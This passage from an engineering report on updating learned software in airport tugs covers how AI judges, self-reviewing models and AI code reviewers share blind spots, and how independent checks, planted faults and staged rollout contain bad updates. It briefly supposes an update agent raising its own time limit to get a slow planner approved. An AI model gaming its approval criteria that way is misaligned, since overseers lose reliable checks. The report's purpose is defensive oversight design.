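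The study also used some models as judges, marking other models' answers against their own. The judges scored less accurate models too high, especially models from the same company, because shared wrong answers counted as correct. They scored more accurate models too low because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. If an operator lets the current model judge its successor, the judge may therefore reject a real improvement, just as the bad labels led to the rejection of the detector that found people in rain capes.

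Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in more detail. Their measure adjusts for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and accounts for the probability each model assigned to every option. One of their judges assessed 38 models, with about 8,700 samples for each. The main findings, as Kim and colleagues summarise them, are that judges favour models similar to themselves and that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

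#### Newer models

Studies from 2026 suggest that better models have not solved this problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that six leading models, judging which of two answers was better, were right 89% of the time on a standard set of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.44. By the formula used for the eight mathematics answers, six such judges are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker, openly available one, though the experiment does not show why.

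Shared errors also weaken voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting did not always select it.

A different type of checker may still miss the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models tended to make mistakes in the same places when used as judges. Possible reasons include similar training and unclear instructions, but the data could not separate them. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o (now an old model), Claude and Gemini models on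 568 questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check research reports and programming work against lists of requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on the research tasks and 21% on the programming tasks. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in the programming tasks as compulsory. These percentages are hard to interpret without the models' error rates, because independent judges also make some errors on the same cases. If two independent judges each got 30% of cases wrong, both would be wrong on about 18% of the cases that at least one got wrong. Still, the result suggests that how many errors models share depends on the task, so an operator would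 have to measure the overlap on the work the reviewer will do.

#### A model that reviews its own answer

A model that reviews its own work may miss a mistake because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it knows the answer but fails to use it. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in the user's message in one version and at the start of the model's own answer in the other, and the model continued from there. Some errors were as simple as stating that 1 + 1 is 3.

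Tsui defined the "self-correction blind spot" as

1 − (success rate when the error is the model's own) / (success rate when the error is the user's)

A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 65% (1 − 28/80), the relative drop in its correction rate. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 openly available models that did not reason at length before answering. The models therefore often had the knowledge to correct an error but didn't use it when the error appeared in their own text.

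Tsui planted the errors in this test, so the 64.5% figure does not mean that models overlook that share of their real mistakes. When he presented mistakes that models had really made as someone else's, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They could therefore have caught at least that share of their own mistakes, but the result also suggests that a second look by the same model leaves most real mistakes in place.

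The blind spot comes partly from training. Many training sets contain almost no examples of someone making a mistake and then correcting it. Training one model on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%. In models trained to reason step by step, the blind spot was small or negative. Newer agents that use such models should therefore be better at catching slips in their own text, but they can still make mistakes that rechecking won't fix because they lack the necessary knowledge.

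### What logic rules out

Theorems by Gödel and Löb concern formal systems, in which a program can derive statements from axioms by fixed rules. People sometimes cite them as proof that no system can check itself, but that claim is broader than what the theorems prove.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a formal system with a definite list of axioms and the ability to handle basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Such a proof would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent.

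Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more directly relevant to updates. If □P means "the system can prove P", the theorem states that

if the system proves □P → P, then the system proves P

The formula □P → P means "if the system can prove P, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, the system can prove this formula only if it can already prove P, so a consistent system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows if P is the false statement 0 = 1, because a system that proved it can't prove 0 = 1 would also prove 0 = 1.

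Control software could be designed to act only when it has proved an action safe, and to approve its own successor in the same way. It can't examine every action that the successor will consider. The natural argument is that the successor will act only on proofs of safety and that whatever it proves is true, so all its actions will be safe. But if both versions use the same consistent formal system, Löb's theorem prevents the old version from proving that whatever the successor proves is true. The old version could still approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but with each such update the software would be able to prove less.

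The theorems rule out only this kind of general approval. The old version can still prove particular properties of the new one, for example that it always sends a stop command within a tenth of a second of a detection. An outside checker with a stronger formal system can prove that the successor's system is consistent, although the checker can't prove its own consistency. The theorems don't limit statistical testing either, because a tug operator who counts the people the tug fails to detect in 10,000 scenes isn't trying to prove that all future proofs are true. For the tug, Löb's theorem is a less pressing problem than missing labels and frozen cameras.

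### What self-checks do well

Self-checks work well when the fault they look for does not affect the check, as with damage to a file during a download. Before sending a release, the operator calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on every part of the file. The tug repeats the calculation on the file it receives and compares the results. With a 32-bit checksum, random damage would escape detection in only about one damaged file in 4 billion. But the check can't show whether the release is any good, since a bad detector that arrives undamaged also has the right checksum.

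Many hardware faults are also easy to catch. A tug might run the same detector on two processors and stop if their outputs differ. If a faulty memory cell changes one of the detector's weights on one processor, the outputs will usually differ once that weight matters. But if the detector never learned to recognise the low baggage loader, both processors will miss it and their outputs will match. As Eckhardt and Lee explain, duplicating hardware works because parts mostly wear out separately, whereas copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Hardware parts can sometimes fail together too. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a system that had two spares.

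Each tug can also test itself before it leaves the charger by running its detector on 50 stored images and comparing the results with those recorded when the operator approved the release. A difference could reveal damaged weights, the wrong version or a failing processor. The test takes seconds, and technicians could not do it by hand on 1,000 tugs every morning.

Self-correction also works better when an outside test supplies the feedback. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models could not correct their own reasoning without such feedback and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. It also cites a broader survey that found no successful self-correction based only on a prompted model's own comments, except on tasks especially suited to self-correction. If an agent rewrites the tug's route planner and then rereads its code, it relies mostly on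 the same reasoning that produced any mistake. A track test showing that the tug stopped 40 centimetres too late on a wet surface gives the agent a measurement it could not have obtained by rereading the code.

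## Making the check independent of the system

Engineers can check the whole update process from outside, just as they check a rewritten route planner with a track test. They list what the checker shares with the system, remove as much of that overlap as is practical, and measure how many errors both still miss.

### What each kind of independence can catch

A checker can differ from the system in its people, organisation, specification, data, method, hardware and time of update. Each difference removes one shared cause of error and leaves the others in place.

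| What differs | Mistake it can catch on the tug | Mistake that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| People | A slip that a colleague notices | A misunderstanding common in the profession |
| Organisation | A weak result that managers want to accept because a deadline is near | A gap in the specification that both organisations use |
| Specification | A missing requirement, such as detecting tow bars on the ground | A case that the authors of both specifications forgot |
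| Data | Wrong labels, such as the missing workers in rain capes | A situation that neither set of recordings contains |
| Method | A weakness of learned models, such as missing people in unfamiliar postures | Conditions that are hard for both methods, such as heavy snow |
| Hardware | A failing processor or damaged memory | A mistake in software that runs on both computers |
| Time of update | An error that one update would have put into both the detector and its monitor | An error that both already had |

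A checker can therefore look independent and still share an important source of error with the system, for example when an outside company tests the detector using the operator's own specification and labels.

Independence of method often means using different sensors. A laser scanner supplies its own light, so in the dark it can detect a worker whom a camera misses. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that using sensors that work on different principles reduces shared weaknesses but can't remove them all. It gives the example of a car that brakes to a stop when its steering fails. On a slippery road, the braking may fail for the same reason as the steering.

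Engineers also need a sound way to combine data from the sensors. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else as it switched between sensors, and it never correctly predicted her path.

The tug could have a monitor with no learned parts that stops the tug whenever the laser scanner records anything solid within its stopping distance. Engineers can understand such a monitor far better than a learned detector, and retraining doesn't change it. But it would stop the tug for a drifting plastic bag. Bloomfield and Rushby see this as a general dilemma, because monitors without machine learning tend to be crude and engineers can't properly assure monitors that use it. They suggest that designers sometimes change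 the task instead, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track. An airport could fence off a lane for tugs, but people would still walk around the tugs beside the aircraft.

### Rules for the tug

The operator should never update the detector and its monitor together. If only the detector changes, a sudden rise in disagreements between the two suggests that the new detector is at fault. If both change, the operator can't tell which one caused the rise, and the two may agree because both contain the same new error. When the monitor needs an update, the operator can install it in a month with no new detector. The two also need separate copies of any code they both use, because a change to shared code would update both.

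The training process should have no access to the held-out test set. The test scenes can be kept on a separate computer, under accounts that the training program can't use. The training program submits a finished release and receives only a pass or a fail. People who had no part in labelling the training data should label the test scenes.

Someone outside the update process should own the pass criteria, including the list of hazards, the margins and the time limits. The update program can read these but not change them, so an agent can't get a slow route planner approved by raising the time limit. The owner should record the reason for any change to the criteria, and make the change before seeing the test results for the release it applies to.

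### Planting faults to test the checker

When a checker reports no problems, there may be none, or the checker may be unable to detect them. The operator can find out which is true by planting known faults in an update. For example, engineers might train a detector on recordings that contain no crouching workers, or make it add half a metre to every distance it reports, and then submit it for the usual checks without telling the people who run them. A separate installation lock has to keep these faulty releases off working tugs.

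Suppose the checks catch 45 of 50 planted faults, or 90%. With so few planted faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. If the checks also found 18 real faults over the same period, the operator can estimate that there were about 20 (18/0.9) and that about 2 got through.

This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, cites research showing that planted defects can overstate how much a reviewer catches. If the checks caught only 60% of real faults, there would have been 30 of them, and 12 would have got through. The operator can make the test more realistic by copying faults that have occurred in service, but it still covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. Nobody tested CrowdStrike's validator with a planted rule requiring a value in the 21st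 position, which would have exposed the gap in it.

Reviewers also need to know how often the work they check is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* reports an experiment in which 30% of drafts contained errors, but the reviewers' instructions gave the rate as 3%. In 29 of 40 reviews, the reviewer looked nothing up, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When the instructions gave the true rate, every reviewer looked something up and no wrong figure reached the client. These reviewers were language models working from a prompt, but a person who has approved eleven good releases in a row may become careless in the same way. Results from planted faults can help correct the impression that errors are rare.

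### The beta-factor model

Engineers use the beta-factor model to calculate how much the remaining sharing matters. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits it to Fleming and describes it as still the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508. The model divides each part's failures into those that occur separately and those that affect every part at once. The shared fraction is β. If each of two parts fails with probability p, then

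P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that two separate failures coincide. If each part fails one time in 1,000 and 10% of failures are shared,

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

Both therefore fail together about once in 10,000 times. If they were independent, it would be once in a million.

| Shared fraction (β) | Both fail, if each fails 1 time in 1,000 | Both fail, if each fails 1 time in 10,000 |
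|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 990,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 43% | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 23,000 |

When β is 10%, the first term is so much larger than the second that making each part ten times more reliable makes joint failure only about ten times rarer, instead of 100 times. Adding a third part doesn't reduce shared failures, because the model assumes they affect every part. Reducing β is usually more worthwhile than improving or adding parts, until β is about as small as p.

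#### Where the values come from

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives 1% to 10% as the usual range of β for well-designed duplicate equipment, with higher values when the parts share their surroundings, design or maintenance. Engineers who follow IEC 61508 answer a checklist of 37 questions about a system's defences and convert the score into β. The points for each question come from engineering judgement.

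Field data suggest that such estimates can be too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It recommended values of 11% to 20% for various types of valves, detectors and other safety equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier handbook. The value for gas detectors, for example, rose from 7% to 15%, which roughly doubles the calculated chance that two fail together. Some installations had no shared failures in certain groups of equipment, while others had a great many.

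The estimates for software are much weaker. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) studied a system that automatically shuts down a nuclear reactor in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*. They lacked the failure data to calculate β for software, so they adapted an expert checklist. The system had eight processors running the same program, two in each of four divisions. For failures that affect all eight processors, the checklist gave a β of 0.045 for hardware and 0.43 for software. Software failures that affect both processors in one division accounted for a further 0.57, which left only 0.3% of software failures independent.

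Copies of one program plausibly share nearly all their failures, but the exact figures depend on weights that Shorthill and colleagues chose. If an assessor gave the best possible score for diversity and changed no other answer, the 0.43 would fall to 0.19. Shorthill and colleagues had no failure records to check either number against.

A learned detector makes many common errors, so the tug operator can directly measure how often the monitor makes the same ones. Suppose the detector misses 200 people in carefully labelled scenes and the monitor also misses 30 of them. The shared fraction is then about 15%, with a plausible range of 10% to 21%. This is better evidence than a checklist, but it may not hold for the rarest situations. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that hard cases don't seem to become less frequent as engineers examine more of them.

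### What railway, industrial and nuclear rules require

The rules in these three fields specify who may judge a system and when it needs a different kind of backup, rather than relying on a calculated β alone.

IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels, which grade how reliably a safety function must work. An independent person may assess a system at the lowest level, but the assessor must come from an independent organisation at the highest. In between, the choice depends partly on how complex and how new the design is, so a detector that changes every month would be a strong candidate for an outside assessor. The standard also recommends techniques such as separate monitors and diverse versions, more or less strongly depending on the level. According to Shorthill and colleagues, it recommends qualitative methods over a failure probability for software failures.

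Norwegian petroleum rules are less specific. According to Hauge and colleagues, the rules require "sufficient independence" wherever safety depends on more than one barrier, so companies must take measures to prevent several barriers from failing at once.

EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 as the European standard for railway software in 2023, separates the jobs of designing, verifying, validating and assessing software. At higher safety levels, one person may do fewer of these jobs. The assessor must be independent of the project. A program that trained, tested and approved its own replacement would be doing all four jobs.

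Nuclear rules put the most weight on diverse equipment. Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance, designers consider what would happen if a software fault disabled all copies of a protection system at once. If the consequences would be unacceptable, the plant needs a different means of protection. The reactor in Shorthill and colleagues' study has a separate protection system of a different design, and operators can also shut the reactor down by hand. Bloomfield and Rushby describe nuclear protection as a ladder. The ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if the plant moves towards unsafe conditions, and a shutdown system provides the final guarantee. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target, and the other two reduce how often it has to act.

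These rules were developed for conventional software, and none of the three fields appears to have an established way to approve a learned component that changes every month. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults, and against software that reconfigures itself while running, at all but the lowest safety level. A cautious designer can still use a learned component for functions at the lower safety levels. On the tug, the learned detector would do most of the detection, and a simple laser-based stop that retraining never changes would serve as the shutdown system.

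### Several versions or one better one

Engineers have long disagreed about whether several different versions of a program are worth their cost. Critics cite the shared failures that Knight and Leveson found. Supporters reply that versions don't have to be independent to be useful. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) describes Hatton's 1997 comparison of several versions with a single highly reliable one. He favoured several, largely because developers are so bad at producing a really good one.

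AI has made it much easier to test whether separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed the entry tests and ran on a million cases. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The most common mistake, which involved the smallest circle around three points, appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agents.

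Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the groups failed an average of 131 times, compared with 387 for single programs. But one program had failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. Twenty-seven of the 48 never failed, and anyone who could have identified one of those could have used it alone, without voting.

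Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found less benefit from combining several programs written for the same task. They had twelve language models, most of them small or no longer recent, solve 224 programming problems. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time on average, and a majority vote of five was correct 91% of the time. Because the programs often failed together, voting achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24% when the same model wrote all five. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also coincided more on extreme inputs, where a backup matters most. The best pair of models was correct 97% of the time, slightly less than the 98% that the stronger model achieved alone.

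The two studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. Voting protects well against a version that is unexpectedly bad, but poorly against a mistake that most versions share. A tug operator with 10,000 labelled scenes can usually identify a bad detector before installing it, so a second detector trained on the same recordings would add little. The operator would probably gain more by spending first on better recordings and then on a monitor that uses a different sensor and method.

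Extra versions can still be useful for testing. *Jas* (2026) argues that AI has weakened the economic case against multiple versions, and recommends comparing their outputs to find bugs instead of letting them vote in service. Detectors have to be compared object by object, because two detectors can agree on nine carts in a scene and disagree about the one person. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes per-object reliability measures.

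### AI reviewers of AI-written changes

An AI reviewer is another diverse version, with the same strengths and weaknesses, and software companies already depend on such reviewers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May. Anthropic counted the lines itself, and the figure may be too low because its records of which lines Claude wrote are incomplete.

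A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change at Anthropic. The company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That would be a valuable extra check, but it would still have missed about two thirds of the bugs. Anthropic says its engineers wrote the code in question, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well Claude finds mistakes in code that Claude wrote. Language models tend to make the same errors, so Claude could well catch a smaller share of those mistakes.

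People can't easily do the remaining checking themselves. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem in 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

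| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same or fell slightly, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects and incidents. They also studied only one business software company. A system's failure to detect a worker might not show up in such figures for years.

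An operator who uses AI to review changes to the tug's route planner should therefore apply the same rules as for any other checker. The reviewer should come from a different model family than the agent that wrote the change and work from different evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that different models still fail together when they rely on the same faulty information. If the agent's summary wrongly states that a change can't affect braking, three reviewers who trust that summary may all approve it. *Counting the Bandages* cites a study in which removing misleading descriptions restored AI reviewers' ability to find bugs, while warning them about the descriptions did not. The reviewer should get the code, the hazard list and the track results, but not the agent's explanation of why the change is safe.

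The operator also has to decide in advance which changes a person must review. The rule for failure-free tests applies here too. *Counting the Bandages* calls for about 3/q clean audits before human review is dropped for a type of work, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. If one bad change in 100 is acceptable for the battery display, 300 clean audits would be enough. For code that can prevent the tug from braking, an acceptable rate of one in 100,000 would require 300,000 clean audits, so a person has to keep reviewing those changes.

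## Installing the update, watching it and going back

Once a release has passed its tests and any human review, each tug has to install it without a technician. The evidence covers only the exact release that the operator tested, so a mistake during installation can make that evidence irrelevant. The tests will also have missed some faults, so the operator has to find them in service, limit the harm they do and be able to return to an earlier release.

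### Installing a release without a technician

The tug first checks where the release came from and whether anyone has altered it. The operator signs each release with a secret key, and the tug verifies the signature with a matching public key that it already holds. A checksum catches accidental damage, but an attacker who alters a file can calculate a new one. The attacker can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. *Firmware Secure Updates Meet Formal Verification* (Tacchella, Beozzo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works under SUIT, a standard for updating small connected devices. The device receives a signed description of the release, called a manifest, and verifies the signature before following any instructions in it.

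The release also has to fit the individual tug. *Lifecycle Management of Automotive Safety-Critical Over the Air Updates* (Guissouma, Hohl and colleagues, 2022) proposes a process in which each car sends the maker's server a "fingerprint" of its configuration. The server then offers only software that engineers have validated for that configuration. The check has to cover the tug's other programs too, because they depend on one another. In an example from Ford's *Safety Recall 25S14* (2025), a bulletin for dealers, updating the main powertrain computer also reprograms two others, including the one that manages the battery, and may reprogram the anti-lock brakes.

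The tug then waits until it can safely stop working, for example when it is parked on its charger with no load. Losing power during installation could leave a computer with neither the old software nor the new. Ford tells technicians to keep a charger on the car's 12-volt battery throughout programming, and explains how to recover a computer left blank. No technician will be there to recover a tug at three in the morning, so the tug should write the new release to a spare partition, a separate part of its storage, and leave the old release untouched.

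Before switching, the tug rereads what it has written and checks it against the manifest. It then starts the new release with its brakes locked, runs the detector on stored images and confirms that every sensor is delivering data on time. If these tests pass, it changes its startup setting to the new partition. If the new release does not start properly within, say, two minutes, the tug restarts from the old partition.

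Finally, the tug reports which version it is running. It should work this out from the files in use, including the planner, the sensor software and the calibration data, because a record of downloading a release doesn't show that the tug is running it.

### What a signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the release and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the release is safe, so a detector that misses crouching workers can have a valid signature. Tacchella and colleagues point out that SUIT offers no guarantee about the content of an update. A maker can unknowingly sign software that contains a security hole, or a malicious component that someone inserted earlier. Attackers can also obtain the key. Signing keys belonging to Nvidia, Samsung and MSI have been exposed in recent years.

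Tacchella and colleagues propose adding to the manifest a list of every component in the release and a set of mathematical proofs. The device compares the list with a database of known vulnerabilities. The proofs might show that the configuration settings obey stated rules, or that an update adds new paths through a program without altering the old ones. The device, or a server it trusts, checks each proof and rejects the update if any fails. A separate party signs the proofs with a different key, because otherwise the update's author could attach correct proofs about some other software. The separate signature also means that an attacker would have to compromise two processes instead of one.

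These proofs could help with changes to the tug's route planner, but they would do little for a retrained detector. Retraining changes the weights but not the paths through the program, so a detector that no longer recognised people could still pass the check.

### The A400M crash

On 9 May 2015, an Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville a few minutes into a test flight, as DW's *Did computer bug cause A400M crash?* (2015) reported. Four of the six crew died. AIN's *Faulty Engine Control Software Caused A400M Crash* (2015) reported that Airbus attributed the crash to engine-control software installed incorrectly during production. Power from engines one, two and three froze after lift-off, and only engine four responded to the pilots.

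Fortune (2015) reported that the software itself had no known bugs. The problem was missing data. AirLive's *Airbus transport #A400M crash caused by “wipe” of critical engine control data* (2015) relayed what people familiar with the investigation had told Reuters, which was that a file of calibration values for each engine's torque, or turning force, had been "accidentally wiped" on three of the four engine control units. Spanish military investigators kept their report confidential, so these details come from Airbus and the press. Computing's *Airbus knew of software problems that caused fatal A400M plane crash* reported leaked findings that Airbus and European safety specialists already knew of the weakness in the software.

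After the crash, Airbus asked operators to check the engine control units once, Airforce Technology reported. Checks of the aircraft already delivered found no similar fault, according to AIN.

A signature on the engine software would not have revealed the problem, because the program was intact. Having four engines did not provide enough redundancy, because the same kind of installation error affected three of them. The pilots reportedly had no warning until the engines failed. If the control units had prevented the engines from starting without their calibration data, the aircraft would have stayed on the ground.

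Each tug has similar data in its own calibration file, which records exactly where its camera points. This file isn't part of the release that all 1,000 tugs download, and an installation program that clears too much storage could delete it. The detector might then use default values and place every person slightly to one side of their true position. Running the detector on stored images would not reveal this error, because those images come with their own calibration. The tug should not move without its file, and could check the file by measuring the position of a marker board fixed beside the charger.

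### Ford's unconfirmed repairs

A vehicle's service record can also list software that the vehicle doesn't have. In 2025 Ford recalled some 2021 and 2022 Mustang Mach-E electric cars for the second or third time because they might not have the correct software, even though its records showed that dealers had completed the earlier recalls. NHTSA's *High Voltage Battery Contactor May Overheat* (2025), a letter from the US road-safety regulator dated 4 March, put the number of cars at 234. By 2 April, Ford's bulletin put it at 622.

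The missing update concerned contactors, the heavy switches that connect the high-voltage battery. According to Ford's defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-130*, fast charging and repeated hard acceleration can overheat them. If they open while someone is driving, the car immediately loses drive power. Ford had first tried to fix the fault in 2022 with an over-the-air update to two control modules, according to Green Car Reports.

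Ford now requires dealers who update the software to obtain a verification code afterwards as proof. Without the code, Ford doesn't pay for the work and the recall stays open on that car.

In June 2026, Ford recalled 255,404 Focus cars from the 2012 to 2018 model years because their engines may stall while driving (Associated Press, 2026). Dealers had recorded a software update on these cars under an October 2018 recall, but an audit found that some of the updates might not have been installed correctly (Carscoops, 2026). For more than seven years, Ford's records therefore did not show which Focus cars still had the defect. Another Ford bulletin covered 4,148 Mustang, Nautilus and Navigator vehicles with the same gap in their records. *Ford Can't Even Get Recalls Right* (Jalopnik, 2026) put the total for that round of repeat recalls at more than 387,000 vehicles. These figures count vehicles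 whose repair Ford could not confirm, so the number that actually lacked the software may be much smaller.

A tug operator can avoid this by checking every morning which release each tug is running and treating a missing report as a failed installation. If 990 of 1,000 tugs report the new release, the other ten may be running the old one, be offline or have stopped partway through the installation. The operator has to find out which before using the month's driving as evidence, because hours driven with the old detector don't test the new one.

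### Releasing an update in stages

In a staged release, the operator installs the update on a small part of the fleet first and widens the release only if set conditions hold. CrowdStrike adopted this practice for its rules after the crashes of July 2024. How much a small group can reveal depends on how long it drives. If a fault shows on average r times per vehicle-day, the chance of seeing it at least once in N vehicle-days is

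1 − e^(−rN)

Ten tugs running for a week log 70 vehicle-days. If a fault appears on average once in 1,000 vehicle-days, the chance of seeing it that week is 1 − e^(−0.07), or about 7%. For a 95% chance, the operator needs about 3,000 vehicle-days, three times the average interval between faults. The same factor of three applies to the number of failure-free demands needed to support a claim about a failure rate. A fleet of 100 tugs takes 30 days to log 3,000 vehicle-days, which is the whole monthly cycle.

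| The fault shows once in | 10 tugs | 100 tugs | 1,000 tugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 vehicle-days | 30 days | 3 days | less than a day |
| 1,000 vehicle-days | 300 days | 30 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 vehicle-days | about 8 years | 300 days | 30 days |

*Time needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once*

A fault that appears once in 1,000 vehicle-days would occur about once a day across the whole fleet. Staged release is therefore good at catching common faults before they reach every tug, but it can't show that fatal accidents are rare enough.

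Trying each release on 100 tugs for 30 days is also hard to combine with monthly updates, because the next release is ready just as the first one reaches the other 900. Most of the fleet then always runs a detector that is a month out of date, and a fault found during one trial delays every release behind it. Updating every three months would allow a month on 100 tugs and two months on the whole fleet. Those two months would provide 60,000 vehicle-days, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that shows once in 20,000 vehicle-days. Car makers usually release an update about every six months once a model is in production, according to Guissouma and colleagues. The operator can still retrain every month, but probably shouldn't install every retrained detector.

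When an update repairs a dangerous fault, delaying it lets the fault keep occurring. If the fault occurs once in 1,000 vehicle-days, keeping the old release on 900 tugs for 30 days means about 27 more occurrences. The operator therefore needs a faster route for urgent repairs, with its own conditions, agreed before anyone is under pressure to use it.

#### When to stop

The operator should write the rule for stopping the release before the first tug updates, so that nobody can explain away a bad result later. A single case of the most serious events, such as a tug touching a person or failing to report one whom the laser scanner detected in its path, should halt the release. A program should be able to halt it on its own, but a person should decide whether to widen it again.

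Operators should count common events and halt the release if the count reaches a set limit. If the old release makes a needless emergency stop once in 100 vehicle-days, 100 tugs running an equally good release should make about 7 in a week. A rule that halts the release at 13 or more would wrongly halt an equally good release about 3% of the time, and would halt one that makes twice as many needless stops about 64% of the time. Lowering the limit catches more bad releases but also delays more good ones. The fairest comparison is with tugs still running the old release at the same airports in the same week, since rain or a busy holiday affects both groups.

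The first group also has to include every type of vehicle and site. If 20 of the 1,000 tugs have a replacement laser scanner that doesn't work properly with the new release, ten tugs picked at random have about an 82% chance of including none of them. *Loss of power brake assist* (2025), a recall summary in NHTSA's records, describes a fault of this kind that affected just eight Mach-Es. An over-the-air update to their anti-lock braking system could disable the brakes' power assistance and the stability control. Some faults also depend on the season, so a first group updated in June won't reveal a fault that occurs only in snow, whichever vehicles it includes.

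### Going back to an earlier release

Rollback can work on a large scale, as when airlines returned thousands of Airbus A320-family jets to earlier flight-control software in late 2025, but it takes preparation. A parked tug can return to its old release in minutes while that release is still in the spare partition. The difficulty usually comes from other things that have changed around the software since the update.

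Stored data often make it hard to go back to an earlier release. For example, if the April release saves each tug's map of the airport in a new format, a tug that goes back to the March release can't read its map or find its way. The operator can have each tug keep a copy of the old map until the April release has proved reliable, but the copy won't show lanes that have closed since it was made. A safer design lets the April release read the new format but keep writing the old one for a month.

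New hardware may work only with the new release. The 200 tugs with new cameras have no earlier detector to return to, so if the April release fails, the operator may have to park them or refit the old cameras. Programs that were updated together also have to be rolled back together, because returning only the detector to its March version could leave a tug with a combination that nobody has tested.

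Security rules can forbid rollback. An attacker could send a tug an old release with a known security hole, and the tug would accept it because the signature is genuine. To prevent this, Tacchella and colleagues recommend giving each update a version number that can only rise. The tug then refuses anything older than what it has, including the March release that the operator now wants back. One way around this is to repackage the March software under a higher number and sign it as a new release. This reopens any security hole that the April release closed, so the operator has to weigh that risk against the risk of keeping the April release.

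The version number also protects a device less if it has been offline for a long time, because an old release can still be newer than the one it has. Such devices are common. Tacchella and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.06 million devices on the public internet whose installed software was 19.2 months old on average. They suggest that each device confirm its version number to the server after every update.

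Before each release, the operator should practice going back to the earlier release on a few test tugs by installing the new version, driving for a day, going back and driving again. Sometimes the earlier release will no longer be safe either. Guissouma and colleagues therefore include a second option, in which the vehicle stays on the new software with some functions restricted. For example, a tug might keep working at walking pace or only in lanes closed to people.

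### A simple controller in reserve

Rollback takes minutes, but a tug can reach a worker in seconds, so the tug also needs a way to contain a bad release while it is driving. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s. An advanced controller, which may be complex and unproven, normally drives the machine, with a much simpler, verified controller as backup. A runtime monitor switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe.

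For the tug, the advanced controller is the route planner with its learned detector, and the simple controller only brakes in a straight line. The planner may stay in control as long as

d > vT + v²/(2a) + m

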